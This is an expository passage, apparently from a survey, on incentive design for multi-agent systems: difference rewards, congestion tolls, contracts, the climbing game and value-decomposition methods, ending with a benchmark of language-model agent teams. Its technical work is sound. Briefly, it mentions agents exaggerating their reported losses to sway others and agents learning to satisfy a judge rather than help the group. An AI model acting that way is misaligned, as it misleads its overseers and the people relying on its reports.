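The agent's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the group objective. This is more than factoredness requires. It makes the game a potential game with the group objective as its potential, as *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) also notes. When agents improve their rewards one at a time, every step raises the group objective.

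In the parcel example, the other robots' deliveries appear in both terms and cancel, so each robot's reward is its own parcel count. In general, some noise remains in the reward because each agent's contribution depends on what the others do. Tumer and Wolpert call the rule the "Wonderful Life" utility. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) lists it among the standard ways to derive individual payoffs from a global objective.

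In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari compared team rewards with difference rewards on a packing problem. Twenty items of different sizes had to go into as few bins as possible, and each agent chose the bin for one item. All the agents used the same simple learning method, which favours choices that have recently brought high rewards. After 200 steps, agents with a team reward needed 7.84 bins on average, and agents with a difference reward needed 3.52. Sixty-four per cent of the runs with the difference reward came within one bin of the best result, and none of the runs with the team reward did. Simulated annealing, a standard search method without learning agents, needed 6 bins.

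The packing problem is small and the learners are crude by current standards, but since the learning method was the same, the reward must account for the gap. The choice of default action also mattered in the same study. A hundred simulated consumers each picked three of four music formats, and their happiness depended on prices and on their friends' choices. One version of the difference reward compared the actual result with the result if the consumer had bought nothing, and the other compared it with the result if the consumer had bought all four. Both versions are factored, since the proof works for any default, but the second led to much better results.

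Tumer and Wolpert derive a default that gives nearly the highest learnability, which is an average over all the agent's possible actions. They tested it on a set of faulty measuring devices, where each agent decided whether to include its device and the goal was for the included devices' errors to cancel out. With 100 agents, those with a team reward struggled to learn, and those with the averaged default did best. The average can be hard to compute because it requires estimating the group's result for every action the agent might have taken.

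A difference reward makes learning easier than the team reward does, but an agent's best choice, given the others' choices, is the same under both, so the equilibria are also the same. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) finds that the two designs therefore have the same price of anarchy, and that for many problems other rewards have a better one. Those rewards don't match the group objective exactly, but their worst equilibrium is less harmful.

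### Tolls

A toll can do for drivers what a difference reward does for agents in training. Drivers already take their own delay into account, so the toll only needs to add the delay they cause others. If a road with *x* users takes $d(x)$ minutes, each user's presence costs each of the other $x-1$ users $d(x) - d(x-1)$ minutes. A marginal-cost toll charges for the sum:

$$\tau(x) = (x-1)\,\bigl[d(x) - d(x-1)\bigr].$$

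On Pigou's narrow road, the toll with *x* drivers is (*x* − 1)/1000, expressed in minutes. The trip and toll together come to (2*x* − 1)/1000 minutes for each driver. With 500 drivers on the road, that is 0.999 minutes, slightly less than the 1 minute on the wide road. A 501st driver would raise it to 1.001 minutes and therefore stays away. Exactly 500 drivers take the narrow road, and the total delay falls from 1,000 minutes to 750.

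The result is no accident of these numbers. Delay and toll together come to

$$d(x) + \tau(x) = x\,d(x) - (x-1)\,d(x-1).$$

The right side is the road's total delay with the driver minus its total delay without the driver, so the toll turns each driver's cost into a difference reward with its sign reversed. Summing this expression over the road's users, from the first to the last, gives the new potential. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving $x\,d(x)$, the road's total delay. The toll has replaced the old potential, which was lowest in the traffic jam, with the group objective.

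The same toll resolves Braess's paradox. With the toll on both narrow roads, a driver who switches from the even split to the new link raises their delay plus toll from 1.999 to 2.000 minutes, so the link stays empty. Setting the tolls requires no central plan, because each toll depends only on its own road's delays and current traffic.

Whether the drivers are better off depends on where the toll money goes. In Pigou's example, each driver still bears about 1 minute in time and tolls combined, as before. Almost all of the 250-minute gain is toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if that revenue is returned to them, for example in equal shares. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) cites a proof that if toll payments count as a loss to the group, marginal-cost tolls bring no improvement for a large class of networks, including all those with linear delays. The paper also notes that the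 simple toll formula fails when drivers trade off time and money differently from one another. For instance, an operator with a large budget might let its agents ignore a toll that keeps everyone else away.

### When no single change helps

Pigou's example is easy in that a single driver can improve any uneven split. In other cases, several agents must move together to improve the result, and a factored reward gives none of them a reason to move first.

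A variant of the earlier three-agent example illustrates this. Each agent now has a job that it can run in a short way or a long way. The short way uses the agent's own three servers, two of type A and one of type B. The long way uses the other two agents' four A servers and the B server of the next agent in the circle. As before, a server takes as many seconds per job as it has users.

If all three agents take the short way, each job takes 3 seconds and the total is 9. If all three take the long way, every A server has two users and every B server has one, so each job takes 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 seconds and the total is 27. Without tolls, this jam would not last, because an agent could finish sooner by returning to its own servers. It would be the third user on two of them and the second on the other, so its job would take 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 seconds.

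With marginal-cost tolls, however, the agent's time and tolls add up to 13 seconds whether it stays or returns. Returning would save it 1 second but delay the others by a total of 1 second, so the group total would stay at 27 seconds. Because the toll correctly accounts for that delay, the agent has no reason to move, and the jam becomes an equilibrium with three times the lowest possible total time.

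Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that 3 is the worst possible ratio for marginal-cost tolls when a few agents share resources with linear delays. With no toll at all, the worst ratio is only 2.5. They also calculated the best toll that uses only local information about each resource:

| Type of toll | Worst ratio, linear delays | Worst ratio, quadratic delays |
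|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 |
| Marginal-cost | 3.00 | 13.00 |
| Best local toll | 2.01 | 5.10 |
| Best local toll that ignores current traffic | 2.15 | 5.33 |

Even a toll that doesn't vary with traffic comes close to the best local toll here, so it is attractive where counting users is expensive or unreliable. But the figures are for the worst network an adversary could construct for each toll. The marginal-cost toll always makes the best outcome an equilibrium, and on a fixed network its other equilibria also become nearly optimal as the number of drivers grows. The marginal-cost toll therefore remains a good choice for a city with thousands of cars, but it may not be for five agents that share a dozen servers.

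Altruism can have the same effect as the toll. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies agents that weight the group's cost by $\alpha$ and their own by $1-\alpha$. With linear delays, the worst ratio is $(5+4\alpha)/(2+\alpha)$, which rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for agents that care only about the group. An altruistic agent is reluctant to leave a bad arrangement if leaving would hurt the others at first. When each agent needs only one of several interchangeable resources, altruism instead lowers the worst ratio from 4/3 to 1, provided the agents settle on fixed choices.

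These worst equilibria are fragile, though. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that where the ratio reaches its maximum, every agent does equally well with its current choice or its part in the best arrangement. In the three-agent example, both take 13 seconds. If one agent returns to its own servers, the other two gain by doing the same. A little random exploration could therefore be enough to end the jam. Agents can get stuck more firmly at a poor joint choice when staying is strictly better, as in the joint-task game with shared rewards.

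### Agents that adjust their own incentives

Both the difference reward and the toll need someone who knows the group objective and can impose the rule. Other designs let the agents work out a compromise among themselves.

In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), agents estimate the price of anarchy as they learn and change their objectives to reduce it. Computing the true value would require knowing every equilibrium, so each agent instead estimates an upper bound for only the small region that the group passes through in one learning step. To a first approximation, this bound goes up when the agent's own loss is rising.

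Each agent also divides its loss among the members of the group, including itself, and each member counts its share as its own loss. At the start, an agent keeps 99 per cent of its loss. It leaves the shares alone if its loss is falling and changes them if its loss is rising. Agents that learn by trial and error test a slightly different split for a random number of steps and move away from it if their loss grew in the meantime. Because the shares always add up to 1, the agents can't improve their figures by inventing rewards.

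In one test, four simulated drivers used a version of Braess's network in which adding a link lengthens every trip from 65 minutes to 80. When drivers minimised only their own time, their trips took 80 minutes. With D3C, the average trip took close to 65. D3C also reduced the price of anarchy from 10/9 to 1 in a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

D3C had a different benefit in Cleanup, a game with five agents. Agents earn rewards for eating apples, but the apples grow only if some agent cleans the river, which earns nothing. When Gemp and colleagues trained the agents to maximise their total reward, three ate apples and two only cleaned. With D3C, the agents took turns and all earned something. Cooperation was less stable in a coin-collecting game, where agents sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while.

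D3C assumes that agents tell each other their true rewards. An agent that exaggerated its losses could get the others to act in its favor, so the method suits agents run by a single operator better than agents run by unrelated operators.

A binding contract relies less on trust. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a rule for transferring rewards, which takes effect only if all the others accept. In the server game, A could propose that an agent that retries immediately must give 2.5 points to one that waits. If both retry immediately, the transfers cancel out.

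| | B waits | B retries at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A retries at once** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Waiting is now better whatever the other agent does. Each agent gets 3 points with the contract and 1 without it, so both have a reason to sign. The contract only moves points from one agent to the other. It doesn't force anyone to wait or add a group reward from outside. Voluntary gifts would not make waiting the better choice, because an agent that already has what it wanted has no reason to give points away.

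Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, in general, contracts make every equilibrium without empty threats optimal for the group if one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, everyone can observe the state of the game, and the range of possible contracts is rich enough. The other agents accept any contract that leaves them at least as well off as they would be without one, so the proposer can keep the whole surplus above that level. It therefore gains the most by making the group's total as large as possible.

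A contract does not necessarily split the points fairly. In the server game, A could also demand 2 points for signing. A would then get 5 points and B would get 1, the same as B gets without a contract. If several agents may propose contracts, the split can be fairer, but the total is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts raised the total reward to the optimum in a prisoner's dilemma. They also helped in a traffic game in which an ambulance loses 100 points for every moment of delay and the cars in front lose only 1. The cars gain nothing by letting the ambulance through, so they do it only if the ambulance can pay them. Standard learning methods did less well at learning to use contracts in Cleanup with four or eight agents. To address this, the researchers had agents play under random contracts first, so that they learned roughly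 what each contract was worth before they proposed or accepted any. But the researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, such as a payment for each piece of waste removed.

### What the designer has to know

Every design so far depends on information that may be missing or false. Somebody first has to choose the group objective. Wolpert and Tumer point out that an economy has no built-in measure of success, and that an outsider could choose average output or something else. If the objective leaves people out, a factored reward makes matters worse for them. For example, a difference reward based on competing sellers' joint profit would help the sellers learn faster to keep prices high for buyers.

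The designer must also measure the externality. If an attacker makes the toll booth on Pigou's narrow road count 300 drivers who don't exist, the toll is 0.3 minutes too high and only 350 real drivers take the road. The total delay is 772.5 minutes, not much worse than the optimum of 750. With 1,000 false drivers, nobody takes the narrow road and the total is back at 1,000 minutes. A moderate error does little damage in this example because the total changes slowly near its lowest point, but a large one removes the whole benefit of the toll.

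A designer often needs information that only the agents have. Suppose two operators want the same hour on a fast server, which is worth 8 points to one and 5 to the other. If the hour goes free to whoever reports the higher value, both will exaggerate. A payment modelled on the difference reward solves this problem. The winner pays the value that the other operator loses because of the winner's presence, which is 5 points. The first operator can't lower this price by misreporting. If it reports 20, it still pays 5, and if it reports 4, it loses an hour worth 8 points to it that it could have bought for 5.

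This is the simplest case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which makes honest reporting the best strategy in many other settings. But Gemp and colleagues cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that no mechanism can always make the best use of resources, balance its budget, attract voluntary participants and leave nobody with a reason to misreport, all at once. Wolpert and Tumer observe that a designer who builds the agents can avoid this problem, because the designer chooses the agents' goals and so doesn't need to induce them to report honestly.

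Even when every agent is honest, difference rewards can add up to more or less than the group earned. In the joint-task game, the pair earns 8 points if both agents take part and nothing if one is missing, so each agent's difference reward is 8 and the total is 16. If two scouts report the same discovery, each has a difference reward of zero, because the other would have reported it anyway. This mismatch doesn't matter when rewards are only numbers in a training program, but it causes budget problems when they are payments to other operators.

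One way to keep within the budget is to pay each agent its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed. These payments always add up to the group's total value. *Compensation Design* (2026) shows that when the budget is fixed and participants' costs are private, sharing by the Shapley value may leave no equilibrium in fixed choices. Agents could keep joining and leaving indefinitely.

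### Incentives for language-model agents

Language models have recently begun to design rewards for other agents. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol write reward programs for two simulated cooks, who then learned by trial and error. In the kitchen that proved hardest, a counter separates the cooks, and the one who can reach the ingredients must pass them to the other, who cooks the soup.

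When the cooks were rewarded only for delivered soups and split the reward equally, they learned nothing, because they almost never delivered a soup by chance. The game's built-in bonuses for intermediate steps also failed, because they gave 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, even one nobody had ordered. In 150 test episodes, the cooks delivered 407 soups, all of them wrong, and most had one onion instead of three.

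The bonuses also went only to the cook that performed the step, so the cook that passed the ingredients got nothing for it. When Urgun and Gungor split the same bonuses equally between the cooks, the average score rose from 0.4 to 65.6. They then changed the best reward program that the language model had found so that the cook at the pot got all the credit for adding an ingredient. The team's total reward was unchanged, but the score fell to 0.4 again because the other cook stopped passing ingredients. For agents that learn from individual rewards, the division of a reward can matter as much as its size.

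The language model wrote better rewards when it received measurements of such problems. In one version, a diagnostic program measured whether a proposed reward favoured useless actions, such as starting to cook an incomplete soup. The model used these measurements to revise the reward, and the cooks scored 87.2. Without the measurements, the same model with the same tools produced rewards that led to a score of 37.3. The advantage was much smaller in a second kitchen, at 380.4 against 372.1, where the model found the main fault without the measurements. Each figure is an average of only five training runs, and the researchers had to write separate diagnostics for each task.

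Incentives are harder to set for agents that run on language models. Their operators usually buy an already trained model from another company, so they can't choose its rewards as freely as Wolpert and Tumer assumed. They can write instructions, restrict tools, check results and decide which agents to use again. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) compares them to employers who can't see everything their employees do or want. The paper recommends better monitoring or feedback based on outcomes when an agent's actions are hidden, and stricter screening when its goals are hidden, with tests that can tell superficial good behaviour from robust good behaviour. A difference reward could serve as the feedback, but it can't replace the screening, since an agent that wants something else may care little about the reward.

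Some mechanisms work without a numerical measure of an agent's goals. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes an auction in which several language models write one text together. For each word or part of a word, every model submits a bid and its probabilities for what should come next. The mechanism combines the probabilities into one distribution and charges the bidders. This requires only that each bidder prefers the combined distribution to be closer to its own.

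Most cooperation between such agents is less clearly defined than an auction. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that many rules in agent networks are written procedures and loosely structured agreements, while methods that design mechanisms automatically still mostly assume explicit payoffs, a finite list of actions and a fairly stable environment. A contract to pay 2.5 points for an immediate retry is easy to enforce, but a contract to "share relevant findings promptly" needs somebody to judge what was relevant. Agents that know how this is judged can learn to satisfy the judge instead of helping the group.

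## Why agents that learn together can miss the best joint outcome

Agents that learn by trial and error may settle on a much worse joint outcome than they could have reached, even when they all receive the same team reward, because each has to judge its own actions while the others are also experimenting.

### The climbing game

The standard example comes from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Two agents each pick one of three actions, and both receive the reward shown in the table for that pair of actions.

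| | A: bold | A: middle | A: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: bold** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B: middle** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B: safe** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Two agents that knew the table could immediately agree on the outcome worth 11. Learners don't know the table, so they try actions at random and track the average reward from each. While each agent picks all three actions equally often, A's average for bold approaches (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, and its averages for middle and safe approach −7.7 and 3.7. B's averages approach −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Safe has the highest average for both agents, so they both choose it and get 5.

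Researchers call this mistake relative overgeneralisation. Each agent has judged the bold action by how well it does with a partner acting at random, and such a partner usually makes it fail.

The agents then improve one at a time, which gives the game its name. With A on safe, B can get 6 instead of 5 by moving to middle. But if A still spends a share $\epsilon$ of its rounds on the other two actions, split evenly, B can expect $6 - 17.5\epsilon$ from middle and $5 - 5\epsilon$ from safe, so middle is better only if $\epsilon$ is below 8 per cent. After B has moved, A gains by following it to middle if B experiments in less than about 5 per cent of rounds. The pair then earns 7.

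The agents stop improving at 7 because if either one tries bold alone, both get −30. B would need to expect A to play bold about 73 per cent of the time before bold became B's best choice, and A would need to expect it from B about 77 per cent of the time. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, the agents moved from 5 to 6 to 7 and stayed there.

Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that see each other's actions and learn a separate value for each of the nine joint outcomes, but the extra information helped surprisingly little. Such an agent may have learned that two bold actions give a reward of 11, but it predicts its partner's next action from the partner's past ones. If the partner has played middle for a thousand rounds, the agent expects to lose 30 by playing bold.

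Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, every agent keeps trying every action, and the share of experiments fades to zero. The outcome worth 7 is an equilibrium, so this result doesn't rule out stopping there. As experiments become rarer, each step of the climb also takes longer than the last, because the agents need more contrary experience to switch actions and collect it less often.

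In a companion game, two agents earn 10 points for choosing either of two good matching pairs of actions and 2 points for a fallback pair, but they are penalized if each chooses an action from a different good pair. Against a partner who chooses at random, the good actions score worse on average than the fallback once the penalty exceeds 8 points. In the simulations, the agents became less likely to reach a 10-point outcome as the penalty grew.

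One remedy is optimism, or judging an action by the best reward it could lead to. With a penalty of 10, pure optimism did badly because two pairs of actions were equally good and the agents kept guessing different ones. Agents that weighted their optimism by how likely their partner was to match them got a reward of 10 every time, but this method works only for agents that can see their partner's actions. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies similar optimism to neural networks by having each agent assume that the others will do their part in the best outcome.

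Researchers still use the climbing game as a test, for example in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) and *QSIM* (2026).

### A moving target

The usual guarantees for a single learner assume that its environment follows fixed rules. In the climbing game, the payoffs stayed the same, but middle was worth −7.7 to A at the start and 7 at the end because B's behavior had changed. A's early experience, though accurate at the time, was misleading later.

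A common shortcut treats the other agents as part of the environment and applies a single-agent method. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is correct when the other agents' policies are fixed, but not when they are learning at the same time.

When agents share a reward, their changes in strategy at least tend to stop, because the reward is a potential function. When their interests conflict, learning may never settle. The simplest case is matching pennies, where two agents, A and B, each show heads or tails. A wins a point from B if the coins match, and B wins a point from A if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

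Let *x* be the probability that A shows heads and *y* the probability that B does. If both use exponential weights with very small steps, the probabilities change at the rates

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

Under the first equation, $x(1-x)$ grows at a relative rate of $2(1-2x)(2y-1)$, and under the second, $y(1-y)$ shrinks at the same relative rate. Their product therefore stays constant, and the agents circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

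For example, suppose A shows heads 80 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent. B learns to avoid heads, and by the time B falls to 20 per cent, A has fallen to 50. A follows B towards tails and reaches 20 per cent as B returns to 50. B then rises to 80 per cent, and A follows until both are back where they started. With larger steps, the product shrinks in every round, so the agents spiral outwards and become more predictable.

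Over a full circle, each agent shows heads half the time and breaks even, so the problem does not show up in measures based on averages, such as regret. But the agents can be far from equilibrium at any moment. An outsider who played B while it was showing heads 80 per cent of the time could win 0.6 points a round.

Learners that use the last round to forecast the next can reduce this circling. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) derives fast rates at which agents' actual behaviour, not just its average, approaches equilibrium in harmonic games. This class includes matching pennies, and the paper gives three-player examples in which the players' total loss isn't constant. However, Garrido-Merchán discusses impossibility theorems for a broad class of learning rules in which agents adjust without knowing each other's payoffs. No rule in this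 class converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

Larger games can produce chaos, where a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs have nothing in common. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) studies two players who score each action by its past success and favour those with high scores. Their behaviour may repeat in a cycle or change chaotically, depending on how fast they forget and how strongly they respond to the scores. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the analysis to more players, and notes that this learning rule is a reasonably good match for how people learn simple games.

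Even in a potential game, agents may never settle if many of them move at once, because the argument that improvements must end applies to agents that move one at a time. Suppose 51 agents use one server and 49 use another that is equally fast. If all 51 switch to the less crowded server together, it gets all 100 agents, and in the next round they all switch back. According to *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022), learning in such games can become chaotic when agents respond strongly to congestion. Giving less weight to old experience tends to make the learning more stable, and in one case the agents at worst alternate between two states.

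### When independent learning does converge

Small steps help, and for one important class of games they are enough. In most applications, the agents' actions change the situation. For example, when one robot moves a shelf, it changes the warehouse for the others. Each agent therefore needs a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy gradient methods adjust these probabilities step by step to increase the agent's expected long-run reward.

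Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, carried the idea of a potential over to this setting. In a Markov potential game, one function $\Phi$ tracks every agent's long-run reward. If agent *i* alone changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$, then from every starting state *s*,

$$\Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = V^i_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V^i_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

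where $V^i_s$ is the agent's expected total reward from that state, with later rewards usually counting for less. Leonardos and colleagues proved that if every agent in such a game independently follows its own policy gradient, with small enough steps, the group converges to a Nash equilibrium. The number of steps grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

Checking each state separately is not enough to tell whether a game is a Markov potential game. A game can have a potential in every state and still not be one, because an agent's action also affects which state comes next, and the agents may prefer different states. Conversely, some Markov potential games contain states in which the agents' immediate interests are directly opposed.

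Games with a shared reward always qualify, so the theorem covers the climbing game. However, two agents that both play middle already satisfy its guarantee. Garrido-Merchán also notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the less risky equilibrium, even if another gives a higher reward. In the joint-task game from the beginning, the less risky equilibrium is for each agent to do a solo task.

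### Training together, acting alone

Instead of letting its agents learn independently, a single operator can train them in a simulator, where one program has access to every agent's observations and actions, and then deploy each agent to act on its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes this as the most common approach to cooperative multi-agent learning. It avoids the moving-target problem because the program can learn the value of a joint action, which doesn't depend on what each agent is trying at the moment.

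The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million. The agents also can't look up the best joint action together once they are deployed. Value decomposition addresses both problems by giving each agent private scores $Q_i$ for its own actions, which the program combines into an estimate *Q* of the joint value. The ten agents then need to compare only 50 scores in total.

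The private scores are useful only if they lead to the right joint action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this requirement the individual-global-max condition. Leaving out the agents' observations, it is

$$\arg\max_{a}\, Q(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \Bigl(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(a_1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(a_n)\Bigr).$$

Each agent's best action must be its part of the best joint action. If this holds, agents that each choose the action with their highest private score also achieve the highest joint value, without communicating.

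The simplest way to secure the condition is to make the joint value a sum, $Q = Q_1 + \dots + Q_n$. The sum is highest when every term is highest. This is the method of value-decomposition networks, or VDN, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced for agents with a single joint reward. *QMIX* (2018) is more general. It combines the scores with a neural network whose output may never fall when one of the private scores rises:

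$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

The condition still holds. If the agents start from any joint action and take turns switching, each to the action with its highest private score, no switch can lower the joint value, so the result is at least as good as the starting point.

Suppose two robots earn 10 points if both lift a crate and nothing otherwise. VDN can't represent these payoffs because it sums a separate value for each robot, so one robot's lifting would have to add the same amount whatever the other does. QMIX can represent them because lifting is never worse than not lifting.

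Neither a sum nor a monotone combination of private scores can represent the climbing game. If B plays bold, A loses 41 points by switching from bold to middle. If B plays middle, A gains 37 by the same switch. In a sum, the switch must change the total by the same amount whatever B plays. A monotone combination lets the amount vary, but the switch can't raise the total in one case and lower it in the other, because A's private scores rank bold and middle in one fixed order. The *QMIX* paper states more generally that its method can't exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment.

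In this example, the inexact representation also leads to the wrong action, though that isn't always so. Suppose the training data contain all nine joint actions equally often. The sum and the monotone combination that fit the table with the least squared error then give the following values.

| Joint action | True payoff | Best sum | Best monotone fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bold | 11 | −9.2 | 4.3 |
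| Both middle | 7 | −9.9 | −17.7 |
| B middle, A safe | 6 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Both safe | 5 | 8.8 | 5.0 |

Both fits rank the pair of safe actions first. The penalties of −30 lower the fitted values of all outcomes in the same row or column. This is relative overgeneralisation again, now inside the central program. The monotone fit estimates the best outcome far more accurately than the sum does, but it still ranks the outcome worth 5 above the one worth 11.

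Son and colleagues observed the same failure in trained networks. In their game, the team receives a reward of 8 if both agents choose the right action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. After 20,000 steps of random exploration, VDN and QMIX estimated the value of the best pair of actions at −5.4 and −8.1, respectively, and chose pairs with a reward of 0. More training would not have helped. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) shows that QMIX can pick the wrong joint action even with unlimited computing power and updates for every possible action, because a monotone combination of the agents' individual values cannot represent every set of joint values.

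### What it costs to relax the restriction

Sums and monotone combinations are sufficient but not necessary for the individual-global-max condition. In the climbing game, suppose each agent gives bold a private score of 5.5 and the other two actions 3.5. The scores add up to 11 if both agents are bold, 9 if one is and 7 if neither is. These sums are poor estimates of most payoffs, but if each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, they reach the best joint outcome.

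QTRAN, the method of Son and colleagues, looks for such scores. After a correction for what the agents can't observe, the sum of the scores must equal the true joint value at the agents' chosen actions and must not fall below it for any other actions. The scores 5.5 and 3.5 meet these requirements. To find such scores, the program must also learn the true joint values with a separate, unrestricted network, which becomes difficult with many agents. QTRAN also enforces the requirements only through penalties during training, so at any given time the scores may not meet them.

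Son and colleagues tested QTRAN on predators that earn a point if at least two catch a prey together and lose points if one catches it alone. When there were four predators and the penalties were higher, predators trained with VDN or QMIX learned to run away from the prey. At the harshest penalty, the basic version of QTRAN also failed to reach a positive score, while a version with stricter requirements kept improving.

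Weighted QMIX keeps the monotone combination but gives less weight to joint actions that look worse than the current best, so the penalties distort the fit less. QPLEX (2021) uses a more complex network that can represent any values that satisfy the individual-global-max condition.

A method that can represent the right answer may still not find it. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a joint action stable if a program that currently favours it continues to favour it after further training. They found payoff tables for which the best joint action is not stable under weighted QMIX, no matter how little weight the other joint actions get. Under QPLEX, inferior joint actions can be stable as well as the best one, so the result depends on where training starts.

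In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) propose dropping the restriction and letting the network combine the private scores in any way. The network may then reproduce every payoff correctly even though an agent's highest private score belongs to the wrong action. Hu and colleagues present a proof that, in games with a single state, training moves away from such solutions if the agents mostly choose the actions they currently rate highest.

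The proof has a serious gap. The training loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it can't be negative. A network that reproduces every payoff has zero loss whichever actions the private scores favour, so gradient descent won't change it.

The experiments are more convincing. In a game much like that of Son and colleagues, where the best pair of actions earns 12 points, the unrestricted method scored 12 and ordinary QMIX scored 0. In a second game, they scored 12 and 10. The unrestricted method also beat QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX on difficult StarCraft battles and simulated football, where Hu and colleagues added a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations and trained on the actions that agents actually took next. Why it works so well is an open question.

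Tao and colleagues keep the monotone combination but apply it in several rounds. After each round, they replace every payoff with its improvement over the joint action just found, or with zero if there is none. In the climbing game, the first round finds two safe actions, worth 5. The second round then works with this table:

| | A: bold | A: middle | A: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: bold** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
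| **B: middle** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **B: safe** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalties have disappeared. Bold now has the highest average for both agents, and the best monotone fit selects the pair worth 11. A third round finds no improvement, so the search stops.

In randomly generated games with three agents and five actions each, this method always found the best outcome. With five agents it usually did, while existing methods rarely received any reward. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions gave a positive reward, and the method often failed to find them, although it still did better than the others. In a predator game with eight agents and the highest penalty, it was the most successful method, while agents trained with existing methods mostly avoided the prey.

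The extra rounds require each agent to know the joint action chosen in the previous round, and the stopping rule compares estimated joint values. Agents that use the method as described must therefore share information before they act, so they lose some of the independence that value decomposition was meant to provide.

The restriction does little harm in many tasks. Tao and colleagues observe that QMIX suits the StarCraft battles because one agent's action in a single step rarely changes much. Even there, their method was best or nearly best in six scenarios, while QMIX was in three. Researchers also still build on the older designs. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) adapts the individual-global-max condition to environments that may differ from the training simulator, and proves that the VDN, QMIX and QTRAN designs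 can all satisfy the new version.

*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) uses a monotone combination to decide which language-model agents should exchange messages, so the old limit applies there as well. If two agents have found the same error, one report is useful, but a second wastes the reader's time. Whether an agent should send its report then depends on whether the other does, and no monotone combination can represent that exactly.

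## What language-model agents do when they share work and resources

Agents that an operator trains together can make their early mistakes in a simulator. Language-model agents often first interact during real work, when they share a codebase, calendar or budget. Each follows instructions from a different person, and usually nobody has set rewards or tolls that would align each agent's incentives with the group's.

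### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured what a group loses when each user has a separate agent, compared with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users. The separate agents could message each other in a messaging team but not in a silent team. Two of the four test environments also had a solo agent, which worked for one user who owned all the tasks.

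The environments cover a night's computing budget, a queue for testing and merging code before a release, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings made by personal assistants. Of their 77 scenarios, the 74 outside the release queue form a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running it once with a team of agents that message each other takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), so few researchers can afford to repeat such experiments often.

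The table gives the results for two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, as percentages of the best achievable outcome.

| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 messaging team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 messaging team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Personal assistants | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

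The coordinator has an advantage over a team because it hears directly from every user and has no single user to favour. The gap between them therefore reflects both missing information and divided loyalties, in proportions that differ between environments.

### A budget that nobody manages

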